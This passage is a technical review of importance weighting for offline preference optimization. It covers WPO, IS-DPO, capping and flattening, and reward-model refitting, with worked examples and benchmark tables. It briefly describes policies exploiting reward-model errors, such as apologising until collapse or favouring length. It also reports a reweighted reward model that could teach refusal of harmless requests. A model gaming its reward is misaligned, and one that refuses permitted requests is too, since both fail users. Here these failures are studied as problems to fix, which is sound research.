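Suppose a developer has five responses from an old policy, with weights of 0.04, 0.09, 0.25, 1.21 and 8.41. The responses are 20, 200, 50, 100 and 200 tokens long. Only the last response contains a factual error, and the developer wants to know how often the current policy makes such errors. The plain importance-sampling estimate is 8.41 / 5, or 168%. The estimates in the table use the sum of the weights as the divisor instead of the number of responses, which keeps them between 0 and 100%.

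| Method | Formula | Five weights | ESS | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | w | 0.04, 0.09, 0.25, 1.21, 8.41 | 1.38 | 84% |
| Self-normalization | w / average w | 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.61, 4.21 | 1.38 | 84% |
| Capping, c = 2 | min(w, c) | 0.04, 0.09, 0.25, 1.21, 2.00 | 2.33 | 56% |
| Flattening, η = 0.5 | w^η | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 1.10, 2.90 | 2.50 | 58% |
| Relative weights, α = 0.5 | w / (α + (1 − α)w) | 0.08, 0.17, 0.40, 1.10, 1.79 | 2.71 | 51% |
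| Length normalization | w^(1/length) | 0.85, 0.99, 0.97, 1.00, 1.01 | 4.98 | 21% |
| No weights | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.00 | 20% |

With only five responses, we can see how far each method moves from the exact weights toward equal ones, but not which estimate is closest to the truth.

Self-normalization doesn't change the ratios between the weights, so the effective sample size stays the same. It does remove the noise in the total weight. If every response contained an error, for example, the self-normalized estimate would be exactly 100%, while the plain one would still vary from sample to sample. The added bias is about −E_μ[w²(f − E_π[f])] / n. For an f between 0 and 1, this is at most about 1/ESS, and it vanishes as the sample grows. Chatterjee and Diaconis find the same e^D threshold with and without self-normalization. Dividing by the average weight also hides the only warning sign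 in the one-in-a-million example, so a developer should check that average first.

Normalizing weights within each batch, rather than over the whole dataset, makes a pair with a large weight count for less if its batch contains another such pair. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) normalizes weights among responses to the same prompt, since normalizing across prompts would change how much each prompt counts.

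Capping the weights at c limits their variance, because min(w, c)² is never more than c·w and so the average squared weight is at most c. The bias is −E_μ[max(w − c, 0) f], and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. With the normally distributed log-weights from before, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample from 20 pairs to about 4,400, but it removes 60% of the total weight, all of it from the pairs most typical of the current policy. A plain cap still leaves every example with some weight, while PPO's clipping can set an example's gradient to zero.

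Capping the weights doesn't always help. In the classification task of Cortes and colleagues, it made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect caps to be less useful when the large weights are correct than when they come from estimation errors. In reinforcement learning with old responses, Huang and colleagues found that a cap of 8 on whole-response weights delayed collapse longer than the other caps and masks they tried, but didn't prevent it. The collapse followed a drop in the effective sample size.

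The best cap depends on how uneven the weights are. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) caps each token's ratio at the batch's effective sample size divided by the batch size. For the five weights in the table, the cap would be 0.28, which would raise the effective sample size from 1.38 to 3.87. It would also lower the average weight from 2 to 0.19, making the update much smaller.

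Flattening reduces large weights and raises small ones. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues show that, after normalization, w^η is the exact importance weight for a policy proportional to π_θ^η μ^(1−η), which lies between the current policy and the old one. The bias comes from the difference between this intermediate policy and the current one. If the reward is at most R in absolute value, they show that the bias is at most R times the square root of the chi-square divergence between the two policies. Flattening multiplies v by η², so with normal log-weights, η = 0.5 raises the effective sample size from 20 pairs to 8,120.

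TETPO chooses η separately for each prompt, as the largest value that keeps the effective sample size above a target. With a target of half the responses, it would choose exactly 0.5 for the five weights in the table. When Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues trained Qwen3-Base-1.7B on responses that were 32 updates old, TETPO averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for the best of four other methods. None of the four used a fixed η, so the gain may come from flattening the weights at all, rather than from choosing η for each prompt. Ackermann and colleagues use a fixed η of 0.001 for their reward models, which reduces even a weight of one million to 1.014.

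Relative weights compare the policy with a mixture of the old and current policies, α μ + (1 − α) π_θ, instead of with μ alone. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 in the table and 10 at α = 0.9. The weights are exact at α = 1 and all equal at α = 0. They approach the limit smoothly, so unlike a cap, it keeps the order of the largest weights. The bias comes from multiplying each response's correct contribution by 1/(α + (1 − α)w), which gives too little weight to responses that are new to the policy. If the developer draws a share 1 − α of the data from the current policy, the same formula is the exact importance weight for the combined data and adds no bias.

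Length normalization replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. It works like flattening with η = 1/length, so the exponent differs between responses and can reverse their order by weight. In the table, the second response has a smaller exact weight than the third but a larger normalized weight, because its shift is spread over 200 tokens instead of 50. For a pair, the developer normalizes each response's ratio by its own length before multiplying the two ratios.

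At 2 nats per 200-token response, length normalization leaves an effective sample of more than 99.9%, but it removes the variance by removing nearly all of the correction, so the weighted data still follow the old policy's distribution almost exactly. The geometric mean is more informative as a measure of how far the policy has moved per token than as an importance weight.

Fakoor and colleagues also avoid multiplying the token ratios together, by weighting each token by its own ratio only. This is biased because it ignores how likely the current policy was to write the preceding tokens. It also makes reported effective sample sizes hard to compare, because they depend on whether the weights apply to tokens, responses or pairs. At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the usual formula gives an effective sample size of 98% for single tokens, 1.8% for 200-token responses and 0.034% for pairs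 of such responses.

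## Importance weights on offline preference pairs

In on-policy DPO, the current policy π_θ generates both responses in each pair. A developer who only has old pairs can approximate on-policy training by applying importance weights to them. The exact weight for a pair is the product of the two responses' ratios π_θ / μ, where μ is the policy that generated them.

Two methods simplify this weight. WPO leaves out μ and averages over tokens, while IS-DPO assumes that μ is the reference policy and caps the result. Among related methods, *SIPO* (2025) applies such weights to the timesteps of diffusion models, and *TIS-DPO* (2024) applies them to single tokens.

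### How WPO computes its weight

Zhou and colleagues derive WPO from an imagined procedure. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt from the dataset, and the developer keeps the pair, with its known label, only if the dataset already contains it. After many draws, each pair in the dataset has been kept with a frequency proportional to π_θ(y⁺ | x) π_θ(y⁻ | x). Running DPO on the kept pairs is equivalent to running it on the original dataset with each pair weighted by this product. The derivation assumes that no pair appears in the dataset with conflicting labels.

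For long responses, the product varies far too much. A 200-token response with a typical token probability of 0.7 would count about 25 trillion times as much as one with a typical token probability of 0.6. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

w(x, y) = exp((1/|y|) Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The two responses now have weights of 0.7 and 0.6, and a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights.

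This also creates a problem for prompts that allow many good continuations. The policy's own responses to these prompts have low token probabilities, so they get low weights even though they are on-policy. Zhou and colleagues correct for this with an alignment step that divides each token's probability by a reference value for its position. Greedy alignment uses the probability of the most likely token as the reference value. Sampled alignment, the default, uses Σ_v π_θ(v)², the average probability of a token sampled from the policy.

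Suppose an uncertain policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens at every position. The reference value for sampled alignment is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the three tokens get factors of 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. The table shows the typical weight of a long response sampled from this policy and of one sampled from a confident policy.

| Token probabilities at each position | No alignment | Greedy | Sampled |
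|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Only sampled alignment treats the two cases alike. Training with it also gave Mistral-7B the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 24.4%, compared with 23.0% for greedy alignment, 22.0% without alignment and 20.6% for DPO.

WPO recomputes the weight at every step but treats it as a constant in the gradient, so the optimizer can't shrink it by making both responses less likely. If ℓ is the DPO loss on a pair and w is its weight, the gradient omits the term ℓ∇w. At the start of training with β = 0.01, the value Zhou and colleagues use, DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, each with strength 0.005. For 200-token responses, the extra term would subtract 0.0035 from both, reducing the upward push to 0.0015 and increasing the downward push to 0.0085. Holding the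 weight constant also matches on-policy DPO, whose gradient ignores how changing the parameters affects which responses the policy samples.

### Results with WPO

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for one epoch and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for two, with five random seeds each. They used UltraFeedback as the off-policy data. For the hybrid data, they sampled five responses per prompt from the model before preference training and added one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored all six. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

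| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, WPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, off-policy | 20.6% | 24.4% | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3, off-policy | 28.2% | 33.8% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| Mistral, hybrid | 37.9% | 42.0% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3, hybrid | 44.2% | 45.8% | 75.1% | 66.7% |

The AlpacaEval gains are larger than the standard deviations between seeds, which range from 0.5 to 1.7 points, but the last gain exceeds them only slightly. In head-to-head comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 difficult questions, WPO beat DPO about 60% of the time with the off-policy data and about 55% with the hybrid data. However, WPO's average over six standard knowledge and reasoning tests was lower than DPO's in all four settings, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The largest drop on a single test was on GSM8K, for Llama-3 with hybrid data.

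Adding UltraFeedback pairs for the prompts that were missing from the hybrid data raised WPO to 43.1% for Mistral and 48.6% for Llama-3. Zhou and colleagues did not train DPO on this larger set, so the additional gain may come from the extra data. The same applies to their highest score, 76.7% with Gemma-2-9b-it, which also has no DPO run for comparison.

The weight also helped with other losses. IPO rose from 25.0% to 29.4% on Mistral, SimPO from 21.5% to 21.9%, and KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, from 14.9% to 21.1%. The IPO comparison is the most informative because the SimPO and KTO baselines were published models that other groups had trained.

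Using AlpacaEval as the main measure calls for some caution. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used Arena-Hard to retest published Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, SimPO and other methods. All of them scored below the model they started from, unlike on AlpacaEval 2. The paper did not retest WPO.

### The rejected response matters more

Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Weighting by the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO. Weighting by the chosen response always did worse than WPO, and in most settings worse than DPO.

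This is hard to explain if WPO works by imitating on-policy data, since both responses in an on-policy pair must be likely under the policy. Part of the explanation may be that the policy learns little from a rejected response it would never generate, because lowering that response's probability further doesn't change what the policy produces. It can still learn something new from a chosen response that it would rarely generate.

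Weighting a pair by only one of its responses also distorts the preferences, because the weight then depends on which response won. Suppose raters prefer response A to B 60% of the time, and the length-normalized probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. If only the chosen response sets the weight, A wins 75% of the weighted comparisons. If only the rejected response does, A wins 43%. The full WPO weight keeps it at 60%. Weighting by the chosen response favors what the policy is already more likely to write, and this bias can grow as training makes those responses more likely still. Weighting by the rejected response favors what the policy is less likely to write, and a pair's influence shrinks as its rejected response becomes less likely.

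### The missing denominator

Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weight doesn't account for the probability of the responses under μ, the policy that generated them. Weighting samples from μ by π_θ gives a distribution proportional to μ π_θ instead of π_θ. The two match only if μ is uniform, meaning it gives every possible response the same probability.

For example, suppose the data source writes formal answers 80% of the time and informal ones 20% of the time, and each style has the same number of equally likely answers. The table shows what share of the weighted responses is formal.

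| Formal answers from the current policy | Exact importance weights | Weight π_θ | Length-normalized π_θ, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | About 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | About 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | About 80% |

In the first row, the data is already on-policy and needs no correction, so weighting by π_θ counts the common style twice, once through its frequency in the data and once through the weight. This problem is easy to miss because the imagined sampling procedure draws logged pairs in the right proportions relative to each other. But the log already contains more pairs of the kind the source tended to write.

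Length normalization avoids the double counting because it makes the weight nearly insensitive to the difference between the styles. If two responses have 200 tokens each and one is four times as likely as the other, its weight is only 0.7% higher. WPO's weight varies much more when the policy assigns consistently low probabilities to the tokens of one text, as it often does for text from a different model. The weight is therefore better understood as a filter that reduces the influence of unfamiliar text than as an importance weight.

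Ackermann and colleagues accept the uniform assumption as reasonable when the source policy is unknown. It is unknown for UltraFeedback, because the responses come from many models and GPT-4's full token probabilities aren't public. They add that developers usually have access to the source policy.

### Independent tests of WPO

Ackermann and colleagues compared DPO and WPO on pairs sampled from the model they then trained. A larger reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

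| Task and model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% |

Ackermann and colleagues describe WPO's improvement over DPO as consistent, but WPO did better in three settings and worse in the other three. Only the first row averages several seeds. WPO may have had less room to improve on DPO here than on UltraFeedback, because the pairs were on-policy at the start. Ackermann and colleagues also used the length-normalized weight from the public code, apparently without the alignment step that accounted for more than half of the gain on Mistral.

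A second test comes from speech synthesis. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained two speech models on preference pairs. The chosen response was a human recording or a stronger model's output, and the rejected response was the trained model's own output. The models generate speech as a sequence of tokens, so DPO and WPO work as they do for text. The table gives the word error rate (lower is better) on LibriTTS, a set of read English speech.

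| Model, source of chosen speech, β | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings, 0.1 | 3.87% | 4.59% | 4.81% |
| CosyVoice, recordings, 0.01 | 3.87% | 29.78% | 25.57% |
| CosyVoice, stronger model, 0.1 | 3.87% | 3.27% | 3.22% |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings, 0.1 | 9.50% | 18.12% | 13.03% |
| GPT-SoVITS, stronger model, 0.1 | 9.50% | 7.54% | 7.59% |

WPO had the lower error rate in two of the five settings on a second test set, and in half of the ten comparisons overall. Its clearest advantages came where DPO had badly damaged the model, but WPO did not prevent the damage. These are single estimates without error bars.

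In this experiment, both methods also used a fixed extra weight, based on how likely the chosen speech was under the initial model compared with that model's own output. The weight was largest when this relative likelihood was intermediate. When Vu and colleagues tested the extra weight separately with DPO, the error rate was 4.3% with it and 4.1% with equal weights.

### IS-DPO and the pull toward the reference policy

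Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, keep the denominator. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies the DPO loss by

w = min( (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) · (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)), ε ).

The printed formula uses max instead of min, but the text describes ε as a maximum value. With max, ε would be the minimum weight for any pair.

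Their argument concerns the regularization hidden in the DPO loss. Near the reference policy, where the log-ratio gap h is close to zero, the loss on a pair is approximately

−log σ(βh) ≈ log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

The linear term separates the chosen response from the rejected one, and the squared term penalizes large gaps. When both responses are sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of h²/2 is proportional to the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). On-policy DPO therefore includes something close to the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF.

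With offline pairs from π_ref, the average of h²/2 is instead the variance of log(π_θ / π_ref) over the reference policy's responses. For small changes, this variance is close to twice the KL divergence. If the reference policy chooses between two responses 50/50 and the current policy 60/40, the variance is 0.041 and twice the KL divergence is 0.040. For large changes, the two can be very different. If one response rises from a probability of one in a million to one half and the others keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is 6.2 nats, but the variance is only 0.0002. Offline DPO hardly penalizes this shift because nearly all offline pairs contain only the other responses, which all have the same log-ratio, so the gap within each of those pairs is zero.

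Importance weights restore the KL gradient on average. Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a problem with four possible responses. At small β, where the policy moves far from the reference, the gradient of the unweighted penalty could point away from the KL gradient, while the weighted one stayed closely aligned with it. But the reference policy gave each response a probability of at least 10%, so this example doesn't test what happens when responses are missing from the data.

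In the one-in-a-million example, the weights don't help in practice. If the new response is absent from the dataset, every logged pair has a weight of 0.25 and a gap of zero, so the penalty is still zero and the weights only shrink the updates. If the new response appears in a pair, that pair's weight is about 250,000, and the cap removes nearly all of it.

The weight is also exact only if π_ref generated the responses in the dataset. This isn't the case for UltraFeedback or for Anthropic's HH dataset, whose responses came from Anthropic's own models. For HH, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the reference model on data that included the chosen responses, which should bring it closer to Anthropic's models, at least for those responses.

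### Results with IS-DPO

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for two epochs on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries, using a larger reward model for labeling and evaluation. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the other methods moved too far from the reference policy, and their win rates peaked after training on 30–40% of the data, then fell. IS-DPO's win rate kept improving or stayed level, and the square root of its KL divergence leveled off at about 5.5.

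On HH, after one epoch with β = 0.05, the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses was 74.0% for IS-DPO and 71.1% for DPO, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. With a reward model as the judge, the win rates were 84.6% and 81.8%. The standard deviation across three seeds was below one point, but each GPT win rate comes from only 256 prompts, which alone gives a standard error of nearly 3 points. After training on UltraFeedback, IS-DPO won 6.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, DPO won 5.8%, and χ-PO, which penalizes departures from the reference policy more strongly than DPO does, won 6.9%.

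The cap worked best at log ε = 1, which limits a pair's weight to 2.7. At that setting, the win rate on TL;DR was about 92%, and the policy also moved furthest from the reference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between bias and variance.

### Weights that fade during training

A ratio-based weight changes during training because it depends on the current policy's probabilities. DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less likely, which lowers the pair's weight. Suppose the log-ratios to the reference policy reach −10 for the chosen response and −30 for the rejected one. The gap is 20, so at β = 0.01 the margin is only 0.2, and DPO without this weight would still train on the pair with 90% of its initial strength. In IS-DPO, the weight is e^(−10) · e^(−30) = e^(−40), so the pair contributes almost nothing.

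The slowdown begins long before that point. If the two log-ratios stay in the proportion 1 to 3, the weight is e^(−2h). Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gap with weighting is about 1.9 when the gap under unweighted DPO reaches 19. After training ten times as long, the gap is about 131 for unweighted DPO and 3.0 for the weighted version.

Vu and colleagues measured how far these probabilities fall. With recordings as the chosen speech and β = 0.1, DPO lowered the average log-probability of expert speech by 0.35 nats per token and that of the initial model's speech by 1.45. For two 200-token sequences, these drops would give an IS-DPO weight of about e^(−360). WPO's weight shrinks much less because it averages log-probabilities over tokens. The drops in the WPO run, 0.30 and 1.19 nats per token, would reduce a length-normalized weight to about 23% of its initial value.

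Nguyen and colleagues see the fading as an advantage. They observed that the average ratio fell during training on TL;DR and compare the effect to early stopping that needs no evaluation set. But fading weights only slow changes to the policy and don't pull it back toward the reference policy the way an explicit KL penalty would.

The weights can also fade too late. In the speech experiment with β = 0.01, the average drops in log-probability would have reduced a length-normalized weight to less than one hundred-thousandth of its initial value, but the error rate had still risen from 3.9% to 25.6%. The optimizer may be part of the reason. Vu and colleagues used Adam, and Nguyen and colleagues used the closely related AdamW. Both optimizers divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which cancels most of the slowdown if all the weights shrink slowly together.

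In other cases, fading could stop useful training. When the chosen speech came from the stronger model, DPO lowered the log probability of that speech by 0.32 nats per token, but the error rate still fell from 3.9% to 3.3%.

### Bias correction or early stopping

The TL;DR result at β = 0.01 looks more like early stopping than bias correction. A square-root KL of 5.5 is about 30 nats per response, or 60 per pair. Estimating the on-policy loss at that distance would take roughly 10^26 pairs by the e^D rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, so the weights can't have made the old data representative of the current policy by the time its KL leveled off. The main comparison also uses win rates after two epochs, long after DPO had peaked. An unweighted run stopped at its peak would probably have closed much of the gap.

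Early stopping doesn't fully explain IS-DPO's results, though. At β = 0.1, Nguyen and colleagues found that IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and still had a higher win rate. The weights must have changed which pairs the policy learned from, by favoring those whose responses had kept or gained probability.

Zhou and colleagues compared WPO and DPO more directly by training Mistral with each method for five epochs on UltraFeedback and testing it after every epoch. DPO declined sharply after the second epoch while WPO stayed steady, and even DPO's best epoch scored below WPO on AlpacaEval 2. This suggests that stopping DPO early would not have been enough to match WPO, although DPO could have peaked higher between tests. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiments, however, both methods got worse with longer training, so they stopped both after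 100,000 of the roughly 278,000 pairs.

Two more runs would help show whether the gain comes from the relative sizes of the weights or from their overall fading. The first divides the weights by their average in each batch, which keeps their relative sizes but removes the fading. The second gives every pair in a batch the average weight that the original method had at that step, which keeps the fading but removes the differences between pairs. The runs should use plain gradient descent, since Adam would partly cancel the fading. If the first run does as well as the original method, the relative weights account for the gain. If the second does, a developer could get the same result by lowering the learning rate late in training or stopping earlier. The comparison should also include unweighted DPO at its best checkpoint, chosen on separate prompts. Neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Vu and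 colleagues tested IS-DPO, so the evidence for it comes only from the group that proposed it.

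## Weights in the training of a reward model for on-policy learning

In two-stage training, a preference pair's weight affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. Its effect therefore depends only on which reward errors it adds or removes, and some errors harm the policy far more than others.

### How a policy amplifies reward errors

Let ε(x, y) be the learned reward of a response minus its true reward. The best policy for the learned reward is

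π ∝ π_ref exp((r + ε) / β) ∝ π_opt exp(ε / β),

where π_opt is the best policy for the true reward. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by 1 multiplies its relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000.

Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among 1,000 equally good responses, and the reward model overrates one of them by 1. After the policy step, that response makes up 96% of the output. If the reward model underrates it by 1 instead, the response disappears and the probabilities of the other 999 hardly change. Either error barely changes the training loss because the response appears in only about 0.2% of pairs. The average loss rises from 0.6931 to 0.6934.

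*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) argues that a reward model must be reliable on the responses the policy will produce as it is optimized, not only on those already labeled. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, so the policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

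Weights can move such errors from one kind of response to another without making the reward model more accurate overall. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce a Gemma 2 9B reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted answers. They sampled many parameter settings close to the trained model and recorded the loss on each training pair and on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark. If a pair's loss and the benchmark loss tend to rise and fall together across these settings, raising the pair's weight should lower the benchmark loss. For 74,508 pairs, they then solved for weights that should improve results on the Hard part of the benchmark, where the wrong answer has the richer style, and worsen them on the Easy part, where the right answer has the richer style. The table shows accuracies averaged over five seeds, and its "detailed target" sets separate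 goals for five subject areas.

| Test | Equal weights | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, Normal (same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The simple target also reduced Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless requests that a model should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the total, in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27. Setting their weights back to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and left the gain on Hard intact.

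A policy trained on the first version might have learned to refuse harmless requests, even though the overall benchmark score had barely changed. Wang, Donoway and Murfet didn't train policies on their reward models, so the size of that effect is unknown. They also used RM-Bench both to compute the weights and to test them. The weights transferred to other Gemma 2 models, raising scores on Hard by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion, but they raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by only 2.8 points.

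### When the policy moves away from the data

Even with unlimited labels, a misspecified reward model is the best fit only for responses like those it was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues point out that once the policy has changed, a different fit would generally be better, and the reward model's error causes errors in the policy gradient.

A small example shows how this turns into over-optimization. A policy generates short, medium or long answers, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only multiply length by a number φ, so it scores them 0, φ and 2φ. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the number of pairs is unlimited, and the starting policy generates 60% short, 35% medium and 5% long answers. Most of its informative pairs compare short answers with medium ones, so the best fit is φ = 0.54, which gives longer answers higher scores. The table shows the policy over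 two stages at β = 0.5, where each stage's KL penalty is measured from the policy at the start of that stage.

| Stage | φ | Short, medium, long | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 60%, 35%, 5% | 0.35 |
| First stage | 0.54 | 29%, 50%, 21% | 0.50 |
| Second stage, same reward model | 0.54 | 8%, 41%, 50% | 0.41 |
| Second stage, importance-weighted reward model | 0.08 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.50 |

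The first stage helps because medium answers are better than short ones. In the second stage, the old reward model more than doubles the share of long answers, and the share of medium ones falls. Importance weights fix this using the original pairs. The weights are 5.9 for medium-long pairs, 2.0 for short-long pairs, and 0.70 for short-medium pairs. The fitted slope is then close to zero, which is right for this policy because no reward that multiplies length by a constant can raise the policy's share of medium answers above 50.3%.

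A reward model with a separate number for each length would learn 0, 1 and 0 from the original pairs under any positive weights. The first stage would then bring medium answers to 80%. So the weights are needed only to compensate for a reward model that is too simple.

### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues use this idea in off-policy corrected reward modeling, a training method that multiplies each pair's loss by its importance weight under the current policy.

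They prove that the weighted fit approaches the best one for the current policy as the data grows, provided that the weights and losses have upper limits. If no weight exceeds W and no pair's loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ its excess loss on the current policy's pairs is at most

4W R_n + W C √(2 log(2/δ) / n).

Here R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of reward models can fit random labels on n pairs. With W = 1, the bound is the ordinary one for an unweighted model on the starting policy's pairs. A weight of W makes the loss on a pair up to W times as large and W times as sensitive to the margin, so both terms grow in proportion to W.

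The bound soon becomes uninformative as W grows. The language experiments use 278,496 pairs. With that many pairs, rewards between −2 and 2, and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.021W. At W = 34 it exceeds 0.69, the loss of a reward model that gives every response the same score. A pair's weight reaches 100 if each of its responses has become only ten times as likely.

Training proceeds in stages:

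1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs, with equal weights in the first stage.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Compute the pairs' weights under the new policy and train a new reward model with them.
4. Reset the optimizer state and PPO's value function, the network that predicts the expected reward, and continue from the current policy.

The method needs no new labels. Running three stages on a 1-billion-parameter model took 653 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. More frequent refitting of the reward model led to worse final policies, perhaps because the new value function is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset.

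Ackermann and colleagues also update the reference policy in the KL penalty at each stage, whereas ordinary RLHF keeps it fixed at the starting policy. Each new stage penalizes distance from the policy that the previous stage produced, because the refitted reward model should be accurate near that policy.

Moving the anchor also lets the policy get further from π_ref. If the reward model stays fixed and every stage runs to its optimum, the policy after m stages is proportional to π_ref exp(m r_φ / β), the same as a single run with β/m would produce. In the example with three answer lengths, this extra distance lowers the true reward to 0.41 when the reward model stays fixed.

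Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem where each action is a point in a plane and the reward has many peaks. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, so it couldn't fit the whole reward surface. With a fixed reward model, the policy improved and then got worse. With exact, unflattened importance weights and a new reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

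### Results with a gold reward model

In their language experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the human raters with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. The starting policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They trained a smaller reward model on these labels, used it to train the policy, and scored the policy's responses with the gold model. They could therefore measure true quality throughout training, at least as the gold model defines it. The labels contain no random disagreement, so a pair with nearly equal scores gets as firm a label as one with very different scores.

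The table gives win rates against reference responses. RLP-SPG is an earlier method that retrains the reward model on new responses with artificial labels.

| Task and model | Start | PPO | RLP-SPG | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | – | 63.4% | 75.4% |
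| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | – | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for the two-stage method and 1.7 for the three-stage method. The other rows come from single runs. The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO without a value function, and a reward model with only 1 billion parameters. On summaries, PPO and the three-stage method each trained on 300,000 samples, so longer policy training doesn't explain the three-stage method's better result.

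In another single run on summaries with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two stages won 62.9% and three stages won 70.4%. The Qwen chat model's answers were slightly less varied after three stages than with PPO, with 11.3 distinct meanings among 20 answers compared with 11.9.

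The method also beat PPO when Ackermann and colleagues reduced the number of labelled pairs, although both got worse. With the smallest datasets, DPO and WPO did better than either. A reward model trained on few labels has large errors everywhere, and reweighting those labels can't add the missing information.

### What the weights contribute

These results support training in stages, but it is much less clear that the weights are responsible for them. The language experiments flatten the weights with an exponent of η = 0.001 and use relative weights with α = 0.9. If a pair's two responses together become e^100 times less likely (a combined log-ratio of −100), the pair still has a weight of about 0.90, and no pair can have a weight above 1.0023. Halving a pair's weight would take a combined log-ratio of about −693.

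With such weights, the reward model trains on almost the same data as it would without weights. If the combined log-ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, the effective sample size is 99% of the full sample size. In the example with three answer lengths, flattening changes the weights from 0.70, 5.9 and 2.0 to 0.9996, 1.0018 and 1.0007. The fitted slope stays at 0.54, so the policy would get worse, as it does without weights.

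In their appendix, Ackermann and colleagues justify η = 0.001 as giving roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios in the chat task, where responses have up to 106 tokens. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens requires η = 0.0094, and one over both responses in a pair requires η = 0.0047. Their weights are therefore about five to nine times flatter on the log scale than they would be with these values.

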